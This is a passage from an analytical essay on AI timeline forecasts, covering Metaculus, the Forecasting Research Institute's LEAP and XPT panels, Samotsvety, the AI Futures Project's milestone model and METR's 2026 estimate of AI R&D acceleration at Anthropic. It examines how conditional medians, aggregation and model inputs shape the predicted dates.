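A forecaster can avoid the problem by forecasting both parts at once. Manifold's *When will a fast take-off scenario occur* defines a fast take-off as superintelligence within six months of the first AGI, with major social, political or environmental disruption in the same six months. Traders give this about a 20% chance of happening before 2030. To estimate that chance, they have to consider whether an early AGI would make a short gap more likely. The 20% isn't simply the chance of a short gap, because the definition also requires disruption.

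### When the starting point moves

Suppose that superintelligence, as casens defines it, will arrive on 1 January 2032, and that by the end of 2027 some model could pass all four tests for weakly general AI. If somebody runs the tests at once and the question resolves with a date of 1 January 2028, the gap is 48 months. If nobody organises the Turing test until late 2030 and the question resolves with a date of 1 January 2031, the gap is 12 months. The technology develops identically in both cases, but anyone who used the gap to measure how fast AI improves would think that progress was four times as fast in the second.

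A late start of this kind is plausible because nobody has much reason to run an adversarial Turing test. In the extreme case, no earlier system would have been shown to qualify before a superintelligence passed all four tests itself, so weakly general AI and superintelligence would arrive together. Forecasters seem to consider this very unlikely. They gave a gap of less than about a day a 2.1% probability in November 2024 and 1.2% in July 2025.

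Delays in testing also link the start date and the gap, but in the opposite direction. Each month that testing delays the resolution of the weakly general AI question shortens the gap by a month, and the arrival date of superintelligence does not change. Adding the two as if they were independent counts the later start but not the shorter gap.

A superintelligence date can easily be wrong when the AGI date and the gap come from forecasts made at different times. By July 2026 the median for weakly general AI had moved to 23 August 2028. Adding the October 2025 gap of 32.6 months puts superintelligence in May 2031, eleven months later than before. That delay is reasonable if forecasters had become less optimistic about AI progress. If they had only come to doubt that anyone would run the tests needed to resolve the weakly general AI question, their superintelligence date should have stayed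 the same and the gap should have shrunk to about 22 months. The date for weakly general AI doesn't show which of these happened.

An unclear start to the gap can make the question hard to resolve even after superintelligence has arrived. Grilo offered to pay $10,000, in January 2025 dollars, if the superintelligence question resolved unambiguously by the end of 2028, and asked for the same amount if it did not. A forum user, fergusq, objected that the question measures a length of time, so it needs a clear start as well as a clear end. Metaculus might have to resolve it as ambiguous because of a dispute over weakly general AI, even if nobody doubted that superintelligence existed.

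Grilo replied that no money would change hands in that case, so the ambiguity would not favour either side. That is a fair defence of the bet. But Grilo had wanted to bet on the date of superintelligence, and had taken only the definition of the end point from casens' question. A direct bet on that date, with the same definition, would have made the dispute about weakly general AI irrelevant.

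## How forecasting panels state conditional medians

Müller and Bostrom asked their respondents how soon superintelligence would follow HLMI, assuming that HLMI would exist. Forecasters can make an AGI date conditional in the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, gives an expert median of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. Without that assumption, someone with these views would have a median seven or eight years later.

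The institute studies how well people predict events, and its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) answers new questions every month. The panel includes experts (AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists), superforecasters and members of the public. Superforecasters are people who made unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, mostly on short-term political and economic questions. The AGI question was in the wave that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

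Because the panel keeps its members, the institute can distinguish changes of opinion from changes in who took part, which is hard to do with Metaculus's published figures. In this wave it repeated a 2025 question about how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The institute does not make this comparison for the date of AGI.

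### A demanding event, decided by a vote

The panel's definition of AGI is a commercially available system that meets two criteria:

- It can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The comparison is with human performance in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

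The word "every" makes this demanding. A system that outdid nearly all lawyers, programmers and accountants would not qualify if it failed to outdo nearly all psychotherapists. The date therefore depends on the last occupation to meet this standard, much as the Metaculus date depends on the last test passed. In other ways the event is easier to reach than HLMI, because it excludes physical work, leaves up to a tenth of each occupation's tasks to people, and allows the machine to cost more than a worker. It is also well short of superintelligence, since the system need not match the best human at anything.

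A footnote in the same report defines the event differently, as a commercial system first outperforming "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". Top performance is a stricter standard than the 90th percentile, but "the vast majority" of tasks is looser than every occupation, and the footnote has no cost limit. Panelists presumably answered the detailed version, but a reader who saw only the footnote would think the panel had forecast something closer to superintelligence.

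Panelists gave the probability that more than half of LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then the year this would happen if it does. They did not directly forecast when a system would meet the criteria. The question can be resolved without organising a Turing test or buying a model car, and a majority can ignore a trivial exception that would delay resolution under a strict rule.

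But the date is now when the middle panelist is persuaded. Nobody can check every occupation, so sceptics could reasonably hold out for years after a system first qualified, and enthusiasts could agree too early because a model was superb in the few occupations they knew. LEAP is a three-year project, so a vote in 2060 would need a successor panel, whose members might be easier or harder to convince.

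Forecasts of other people's opinions are also easy to misread. Someone who expects 30% of panelists to agree with a statement is not giving it a 30% chance of being true. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanked the institute for revising its report after a critic explained an error involving this kind of framing in another question. The AGI question is harder to misread because it asks for the probability of a majority, though the answer is still a forecast of a vote.

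### Removing the condition

The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority will agree before 2100. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047. The Forecasting Research Institute report omits the condition in its heading for these results, which gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050".

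Suppose a single forecaster gave all the expert figures. Removing the condition would lower the probability of arrival by each date up to 2100 to 80% of its conditional value, just as adding a probability of "never" would.

| By | Assuming arrival before 2100 | Without that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

This forecaster thinks AGI will probably not exist in 2050. The unconditional median is the date at which the conditional curve reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. Linear interpolation between 2050 and 2065 gives 2057 or 2058, though the true date may be slightly earlier because such curves tend to flatten as they rise. The upper quartile moves much further, from 2065 to about 2091 by the same rough method, because an unconditional 75% corresponds to almost 94% on the conditional curve.

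The remaining 20% covers AGI that arrives after 2100, AGI that never arrives, and systems that meet the criteria without convincing a majority. The probability a forecaster gives these outcomes can matter more than the conditional date. Two forecasters with the same conditional curve would both report 2050 to the panel, but if one gave a 90% chance before 2100 and the other gave 60%, their unconditional medians would be about 2053 and 2077.

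The superforecasters' figures imply a 40% chance by 2047. The institute's summary gives no quartiles for them, so estimating their unconditional median requires a guess about the shape of their curve. If it has the same shape as the experts' curve, the median is about 2054.

### Why the panel's medians do not multiply

This arithmetic is exact for one person, but the 80% and the 2050 are separate medians across a panel, and perhaps nobody gave both. Suppose three panelists, D, E and F, give AGI a 95%, 80% and 40% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does arrive by then, one gives an 80% chance that it arrives by 2050, another 50% and another 30%. The medians are 80% and 50% regardless of who gave which answer, and their product is 40%.

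| Conditional chances by 2050 (D, E, F) | D's overall chance | E's overall chance | F's overall chance | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 50%, 30% | 76% | 40% | 12% | 40% |
| 50%, 80%, 30% | 47.5% | 64% | 12% | 47.5% |
| 80%, 30%, 50% | 76% | 24% | 20% | 24% |

Multiplying the medians works in the top row, where the people who think AGI more likely also expect it sooner. Real panelists may roughly follow this pattern, but one could be certain that AGI will come this century and still expect it to take sixty years, while another could expect it within a decade unless a catastrophe permanently prevents it. As with Müller and Bostrom's survey, the remedy is to combine each person's answers before taking a median.

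If the published year is the median of panelists' years, it also gives every panelist equal weight, including those who think the condition is unlikely to be met. A panelist who gives AGI a 10% chance before 2100 still has to name a year, and that year counts as much as one from a panelist who gives it a 99% chance.

The quartiles may also make the panel look more united than it is. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that individual experts' uncertainty and disagreement among experts each made up about half of the total variation in LEAP forecasts. If 2039 and 2065 are the medians of individual experts' quartiles, as seems likely, they reflect only individual uncertainty. Doubling the variance to include disagreement would widen the spread by a factor of √2, from 26 years to about 37. This estimate is rough because the even split is across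 all of the panel's questions together.

### Nearly the same event, different forecasters

The panel's definition differs so much from the Metaculus criteria that readers can infer little from its dates about how its members differ from Metaculus users. Several groups forecast similar events between October 2022 and January 2023, which allows a better comparison. 80,000 Hours describes three of these groups as using the "same definition", but the wording varied.

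The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI and other risks. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes how participants worked in teams for four months, wrote down their reasons and revised their forecasts. To reward accuracy on questions that would not resolve for decades, the institute used reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This encourages careful thought, but it also rewards guessing the consensus.

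The tournament's definition of "advanced AI" combined parts of the two Metaculus questions. It required the two-hour adversarial Turing test, broad knowledge and programming skill from question 5121, but replaced that question's model car task with the game *Montezuma's Revenge* from question 3479, so it didn't require a robot.

Samotsvety (2023), a team of forecasters with excellent records on shorter-term questions, used only an adversarial Turing test. The test required the AI to compete with people who know more than 95% of the population does and can consult experts. At least half the judges had to rate the AI as more human than at least a third of the human participants. Samotsvety told its eight forecasters to read the definition "in spirit", so that they would not worry about a judge identifying an AI that was already transforming the economy.

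The Metaculus figures in the table come from a review by the research group Epoch AI, which filled in some missing values with a fitted curve.

| Forecasters | Date | Event | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | 11 October 2022 | Question 5121, with the model car | 29% | 63% | 83% | 2039 |
| Tournament superforecasters | 31 October 2022 | Four tests, no robot | under 5% | about 32% | 80–90% | 2060 |
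| Tournament experts | 31 October 2022 | Four tests, no robot | about 8% | 54–59% | over 95% | 2046 |
| Samotsvety | 21 January 2023 | Turing test, read "in spirit" | 31% | 63% | 81% | 2041 |

Tournament participants gave only the dates for a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, so their probabilities by 2050 and 2100 are interpolated. The ranges show how much those probabilities depend on the shape of the curve.

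The criteria can't explain this pattern, because Metaculus users gave the earliest median for the hardest event. The tournament's superforecasters gave a median 21 years later for an event that didn't require a robot. On October 31, 2022, Metaculus's medians were 2028 for its weaker event and 2040 for its stronger one, so its users would probably have put the tournament's event between those dates.

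Samotsvety's median date for AGI moved much earlier within a few months. In its previous estimate, the group gave AGI a 32% chance within 20 years and 73% by 2100, which puts the median around 2060 or later, close to that of the tournament's superforecasters. By January, its average forecast implied about a 52% chance by late 2042. Samotsvety says its members may have joined the exercise because they found AI important, and most had at least read a long report on AI risk. That may help explain why they expected AGI sooner than skilled generalists did, but it probably doesn't explain the change, since almost the same people took part both times.

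Samotsvety explains that its forecasters had spent more time on the arguments and had used the latest systems. They also relied less on base rates, such as how often ambitious research programmes succeed, and more on picturing each coming year of AI development. The spread in the table therefore partly reflects differences in how people reason, and a group of good forecasters can change its method and move its date by about twenty years in a few months. OpenAI also released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, after the tournament ended and before Samotsvety met.

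Samotsvety's median date of 2041 for AGI is the mean of eight forecasters' medians, which range from 2034 to 2060 and have a median of 2038. A reader commenting on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* (Yagudin, Mann and Sempere, 2023) fitted a gamma curve to each forecast, combined the curves and got a median of 2043. The combined curve also gives an 89% chance of AGI by 2100 instead of 81%, probably because a gamma curve assigns no probability to AGI never arriving. Two of the eight forecasters gave no date by which AGI was 90% likely, because they thought a catastrophe might permanently prevent it, and the published average of 2164 for that date omits them. If Samotsvety had assumed that AGI would arrive before 2100, as LEAP does, its average curve would give a median of about 2036.

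### The same forecasters, other wordings

The tournament also asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100, which puts the median around 2077, 17 years after their date for advanced AI. Bostrom was born in 1973 and would turn 127 in 2100, so the figure for that year must largely reflect what he would conclude if he were still alive, or what somebody would conclude in his place.

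Hadshar reports that after the tournament, the institute asked participants how likely AGI was by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The median answer was 13% among superforecasters and 25% among experts. 38% of superforecasters agreed with the statement that AGI will arise within 50 years, but only 26% had given it at least a 50% chance by 2070.

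The superforecasters' median chance of a year with more than 15% world economic growth was 3.75% by 2070 but 3% by 2100. If every forecaster had been consistent, the median for 2100 could not have been lower, because the later deadline includes the earlier one. The institute paid no rewards for accuracy in this follow-up survey, and forecasters may have hurried. Still, people with good forecasting records are evidently subject to the same framing effects that appear in surveys of AI researchers.

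All these figures are now historical. The tournament's forecasters have not updated theirs, and by July 2026 the Metaculus median for general AI had moved about seven years earlier. In the tournament, the superforecasters' conditional date was 14 years later than the experts', but on the 2026 panel it was slightly earlier. The panels and definitions differ, but the gap between superforecasters and experts seems to have closed.

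### What the track records show

Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions have resolved, and forecasters clearly underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts with results on three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Result | Chance given by superforecasters | Chance given by domain experts |
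|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Across all 38 resolved questions, however, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The superforecasters' caution hurt them in one field but helped them on climate technology, where both groups expected too much. The experts predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

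The LEAP panel soon made a similar mistake. In late 2025, its median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. It also cautions in a note that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems, so GPT-5.2 solved only two more than they had collectively.

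In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts underestimated it by less, and that leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He suggests reading the leaders' "six months" as six to eighteen months.

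Many of Todd's own numbers were too low as well. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 94% by September 2026. He also gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027. In September 2026 AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, though mathematicians have yet to validate the proof. Less than a year earlier, according to Murphy and colleagues, the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve such a problem by 2040.

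Todd chose which forecasts to revisit, so his ranking is less systematic than the institute's scoring, but both show errors in the same direction. Forecasters did better on the economy, where most correctly expected no large effect on output or employment so far.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of forecasters, mostly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030, a very early date. Their median predictions of 2025 benchmark scores were mostly close to the actual scores. This is some evidence for their view of AI, but people can forecast next year's scores well without having an opinion about when machines will do every task.

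### Why a short-run record may not carry over

Four bad misses on AI questions may provide little more evidence than one. If the four results in the table had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would multiply to about 0.003%, or one chance in 32,000, and their approach would look badly flawed. If a single cause produced all four, such as unexpectedly good general-purpose models, the joint chance could have been as high as 2.3%, and people who make many forecasts should sometimes see events that unlikely. Astral Codex Ten reported in November 2026 that some forecasting experts take this view, which gives no strong reason to expect AI progress to outpace forecasts over the next twenty years too.

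Other experts think good forecasters' usual method, which is to start from a historical base rate and adjust it a little, may fail for AI. The method works well for elections and wars, but on AI, people who reasoned from one big idea, such as that models improve steadily with more computing power, have done better. AI systems built for forecasting now match the best humans on ordinary questions, but they have made the same mistake about AI. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year.

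A forecaster could predict every benchmark score correctly and still be wrong about AGI, because the LEAP definition requires high performance in every mainly non-physical occupation, at limited cost and in a product that people can buy. Benchmark scores have risen quickly while the economy has changed little, so AGI may be further away than the scores suggest. Forecasters who underestimated benchmark progress have a reason to move a 2050 median earlier, but they can't tell from those errors how many years earlier it should be.

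There is also little direct evidence of how accurate anyone's long-range forecasts are. Samotsvety's record consists mostly of questions that resolved within 12 months. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on resolved questions and their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. Singling out the most accurate quarter of participants therefore does not identify the right long-run view, at least on those risks.

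A conditional median is harder to test than an unconditional probability. Nobody can score the panel's median of 2050 until AGI arrives or 2100 passes, because until then it is unclear whether the condition, AGI by 2100, holds. The experts gave an 80% chance that it holds and, if it does, a 25% chance of AGI by 2039. If those figures can be multiplied, they gave about a 20% chance that a majority of panelists will recognise AGI by 2039, which anyone can check in 2040.

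## How model-based forecasters arrive at a date

Model-based forecasters write down how they think AI progress works, estimate the inputs and calculate when an event would happen. Readers can see how they reached a date, whereas the LEAP panel's median shows only what its members expect. The AI Futures Project released its current model at the end of 2025 and had revised its forecasts three times by November 2026, explaining each time what had changed.

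### Four milestones in order

The group forecasts a sequence of events, not a single arrival:

- An Automated Coder (AC) exists when an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) exists when a company would sooner rely wholly on automated researchers than on the best human researchers without AI.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
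- Superintelligence, the last milestone, requires AI to exceed the best humans greatly, not only to match them.

The definitions of Automated Coder (AC) and SAR depend on what a company would choose. This avoids the need for a Turing test or a model car, but no company is likely to face the choice, so someone has to judge what it would do. An AC can also be worse than people at much of the job. If AI makes engineers 20 times faster, a company that gave up the AI would keep only 5% of its coding output. It might therefore prefer to give up the engineers once AI could produce more than 5% of that output without them.

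A SAR does not need to know any law or medicine, but a TED-AI must match the best lawyers and doctors. The group expects each milestone to speed up the research that leads to the next, so a mistake about the coding milestone also affects the forecast date for superintelligence.

### A date from three numbers

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain a simple way to forecast AC from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. The wait for AC is then

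t = d · log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

where u is today's uplift, U is the uplift at which AC arrives and d is the doubling time. In August 2026 Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, 20 at AC and a doubling time of five months. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which puts AC in May 2028.

The next table changes one of his inputs at a time, using other figures that appear in the same update.

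| Change | AC date |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift is already 4, the average answer in an Anthropic staff survey | September 2027 |
| Uplift is only 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound | April 2030 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months, the trend in the staff surveys after a correction | November 2027 |
| AC requires an uplift of 32, the full model's median | September 2028 |

The date depends most on today's uplift, which should be the easiest of the three to measure. The lower bound comes from an experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but thinks these figures are too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

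The full AI Futures Model uses "effective compute", which counts better software as extra computing power. It estimates how much effective compute AC requires and how soon AI companies will have it, allowing for AI that speeds up the research. The authors estimate the requirement by three methods, based on coding uplift, revenue, and METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes at a given success rate. Each author chooses their own weights for the methods.

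### Many simulated futures

The authors do not know the inputs exactly, so they give each one a probability distribution. A computer draws a value for every input, simulates the resulting future and records when each milestone arrives, then repeats this many times. The share of simulated futures in which AC has arrived by 2030 is the model's probability of AC by 2030. The median is the date by which AC has arrived in half of the simulated futures.

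A single run with every input at its median gave too early a date in the first section's example of two development stages, but with the formula above it can also give too late a date. Suppose the doubling time is equally likely to be 3, 5 or 6 months, and AC is equally likely to require 2, 4 or 5 more doublings. The run at the medians gives 5 × 4 = 20 months. The nine possible combinations give 6, 10, 12, 12, 15, 20, 24, 25 and 30 months, with a median of 15 months.

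The authors then adjust the model's distribution for anything they think it misses and publish an "all-things-considered" forecast. Their judgement also affects the model's inputs. An AC must complete tasks of a set length 80% of the time, and in April 2026 Kokotajlo reduced that length from three years of work to one. He and his colleagues cited "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6", an Anthropic model. If the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, this change brings AC about six months closer.

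### The forecasts before November

The first three forecasts were mainly about AC.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's AC median | Halstead's AC median | Lifland's AC median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | – | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | – | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2029 | January 2030 |

Most of the April change came from METR's time horizons, which were growing faster than the authors had assumed. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of their doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. The authors also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept saying that automated research was close.

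At the same time, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their TED-AI medians about a year and a half earlier. Subtracting that shift from their January medians for "AGI", by which the group means TED-AI, gives around mid-2029 for Kokotajlo and mid-2033 for Lifland.

In August the authors added the methods using uplift and revenue, partly because nobody knows what time horizon an AC would have. The three methods gave similar AC dates, which the authors took as "a somewhat encouraging sign" that their forecasts were robust. The authors still differed greatly in how uncertain they were. Kokotajlo's 80% interval for AC ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070.

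For SAR, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030.

### METR's estimate of acceleration

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* provided new evidence on 5 November 2026. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

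The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval does not account for other reasonable ways of doing the analysis, which give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Including models from all developers gives 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the later rise look steeper. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

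The estimate also depends on unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that a document accompanying one of Anthropic's released models gave an acceleration of 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but it is very uncertain about this and thinks other causes contributed substantially in late 2025. Staff said AI mostly assists researchers and rarely makes fully autonomous contributions.

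### From a doubling to a date in 2027

Lifland and colleagues took METR's estimates to mean that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Attributing 80% of a doubling to AI roughly reproduces this figure, giving 1.8 by addition (1 + 0.8 × 1) or about 1.74 by multiplication (2^0.8). Applying the same multiplicative method to METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 gives about 1.2 to 2.4.

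To make AI progress 1.7 times as fast overall, AI must speed up researchers by much more than 1.7 times, because research also needs computing power. Suppose half of past progress came from larger training runs, which AI does not speed up, and half from better software. Software progress must then be 2.4 times as fast. If it grows with the square roots of both researchers' work and computing power for experiments, and that computing power stays the same, researchers must get 2.4², or nearly six, times as much done. These proportions are invented, but they show why the authors treated 1.7 as a very large effect.

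They then estimated the SAR date in several ways.

| Method | SAR date |
|---|---|
| Existing model, keeping only futures with an acceleration of 1.7 from AI in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Research speed-up gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
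| A toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson | some time in 2027 |
| Exponential extrapolation of the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |

Research taste is skill in choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue. The two dates for that method differ because only one accounts for uncertainty in the inputs.

The forecasters got the February date by simulating many futures with the old model, discarding those that did not match METR's estimate, and taking the median of the rest. In the typical remaining future, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026, and automation continued to speed up progress. When the forecasters also required an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later, because AI's effect had been growing less steeply in the futures that met both conditions.

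Several of these methods use data from Anthropic, so they are not independent evidence for 2027. All the authors still concluded that SAR would probably arrive in 2027. They gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. If that range reflects disagreement among them, some have a TED-AI median in 2027 and others a later one.

### A result the August model considered very unlikely

Even Kokotajlo's August model, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would produce an acceleration of at least 1.7 by November. The three methods agreed in August about when AC would arrive, but they all relied on the same account of how AI speeds up research. Their agreement was therefore poor evidence that the model as a whole was sound.

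Filtering does not solve this problem, because it keeps the old model and assumes that one of its rare futures came true. Suppose a forecaster had put the chance that the model was badly wrong at 10%, and thought a better model would have given the November result a 30% chance. After seeing the result, this forecaster should put the chance that the model is badly wrong at about 45% (0.03/0.066). The authors looked for mistakes in the model but reached no strong conclusions.

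The new estimate could also be too high. At the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be an acceleration by a factor of about 1.2. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected this year, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A forecaster who had good reasons for a low estimate in August should not abandon it completely because of one uncertain measurement.

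Mowshowitz was not very surprised by METR's result. Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 about six weeks earlier, and he thinks people who changed their forecasts drastically in November should have changed them sooner.

### Redactions and self-reports

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and METR's team disagreed about it. An outsider can examine the benchmark trend but has no good way to check whether AI's share of the acceleration is nearer 80% or 40%. At 40%, AI would contribute only a factor of about 1.3 (2^0.4) to a doubling.

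Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He says the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agrees with many of METR's conclusions but finds it "hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the research. His agreement is useful because he has seen the redacted evidence, but he is not independent of the company.

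Employees' estimates of their own speedup are weaker evidence. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff said that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave these answers very little weight because respondents put little effort into them and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company equally. In an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) also criticised the sample size, wording and framing of a staff survey.

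Kokotajlo partly defends using such surveys. If staff always overstate uplift minus one by the same factor, that factor cancels out when he calculates the doubling time. Their estimates could then show correctly how fast uplift is growing, even if they greatly exaggerate its present level. But the three-number formula also uses the present level, and the bias might grow as enthusiasm for AI grows.

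### Tasks at OpenAI and Google

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the investor and writer Ramez Naam, is the most direct sceptical response. Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI to calculate that models complete tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with 80% success. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives 33 times that length for OpenAI and 41 times for Google.

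Part of this difference is unsurprising, because METR times people who are less familiar with the work than a company's own experts. Naam notes that this was thought to account for a factor of up to 10. A constant difference would only delay the trend. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so the delay would be about 20 months if the task length doubles every four months. More seriously, Naam claims that OpenAI's task lengths also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. If that continues, the delay will keep growing.

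Both Naam's data and METR's estimate could be right. An assistant that often fails at an hour's work can still double the pace of research if people choose suitable tasks and check the results, but it cannot replace those people, which a SAR must do. So Naam's figures are better evidence against SAR in 2027 than against an acceleration of 1.7 today, although they come from different companies.

Naam also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. They leave open how much AI contributed. Their finding is compatible with METR's result about training compute, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

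### The infinite curve of 2025

The forecasts behind *AI 2027* had a more basic problem. In about 40% of the simulations based on time horizons, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many take

4.5 · (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5/0.1 = 45 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever it was at the start. The model started at 15 minutes in 2025, but if it had started at 15 nanoseconds, it would still have reached 15 minutes after 44 months and infinity a month later. In those simulations, the assumed 10% affected the result far more than what AI could do in 2025.

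Critics pointed this out in mid-2025 and added that the authors had treated the 10% as a fixed number. Lifland disagreed with them about the method as a whole but agreed with some of their criticisms. He dropped one of his arguments for the accelerating curve and treated the 10% as uncertain in a revised model. By August 2026 the group listed disagreement about such curves as a "huge" weakness of time horizons, and it preferred coding uplift partly because the shape of the curve matters less there.

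The February 2027 date does not depend on that curve in the same way, but it still requires a judgment about how much progress speeds up further progress, which is among the hardest inputs to estimate from past data.

### Assuming that nobody slows down

All the November dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The August forecasts made the stricter assumption that development would go as fast as technically feasible, which also rules out companies losing time to caution or bad management. Relaxing that assumption should have made the November dates slightly later, so the change can't explain why they moved earlier.

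Someone who wants to know when SAR will actually arrive has to remove the condition. Suppose SAR has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down, and a 10% chance if somebody does. With a 30% chance of a slowdown, the overall probability is

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%

The conditional median is in 2027, but the unconditional median is later. A slowdown was a realistic possibility by then. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down. The forecasters also want companies to pause or substantially slow development, and want an international agreement to follow, so they are trying to prevent the scenario in which their dates apply.

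The condition that nobody intervenes has two possible meanings, which can give different dates. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and that governments would intervene in 60% of the fast futures but only 10% of the slow ones. If we count only the futures in which nobody intervenes, the chance of fast progress is 31% (0.20/0.65), because this excludes most of the fast futures. If we instead keep all the futures and ask how fast AI would develop without intervention, the chance is still 50%. The authors seem to mean the second, since they are describing what is technically feasible.

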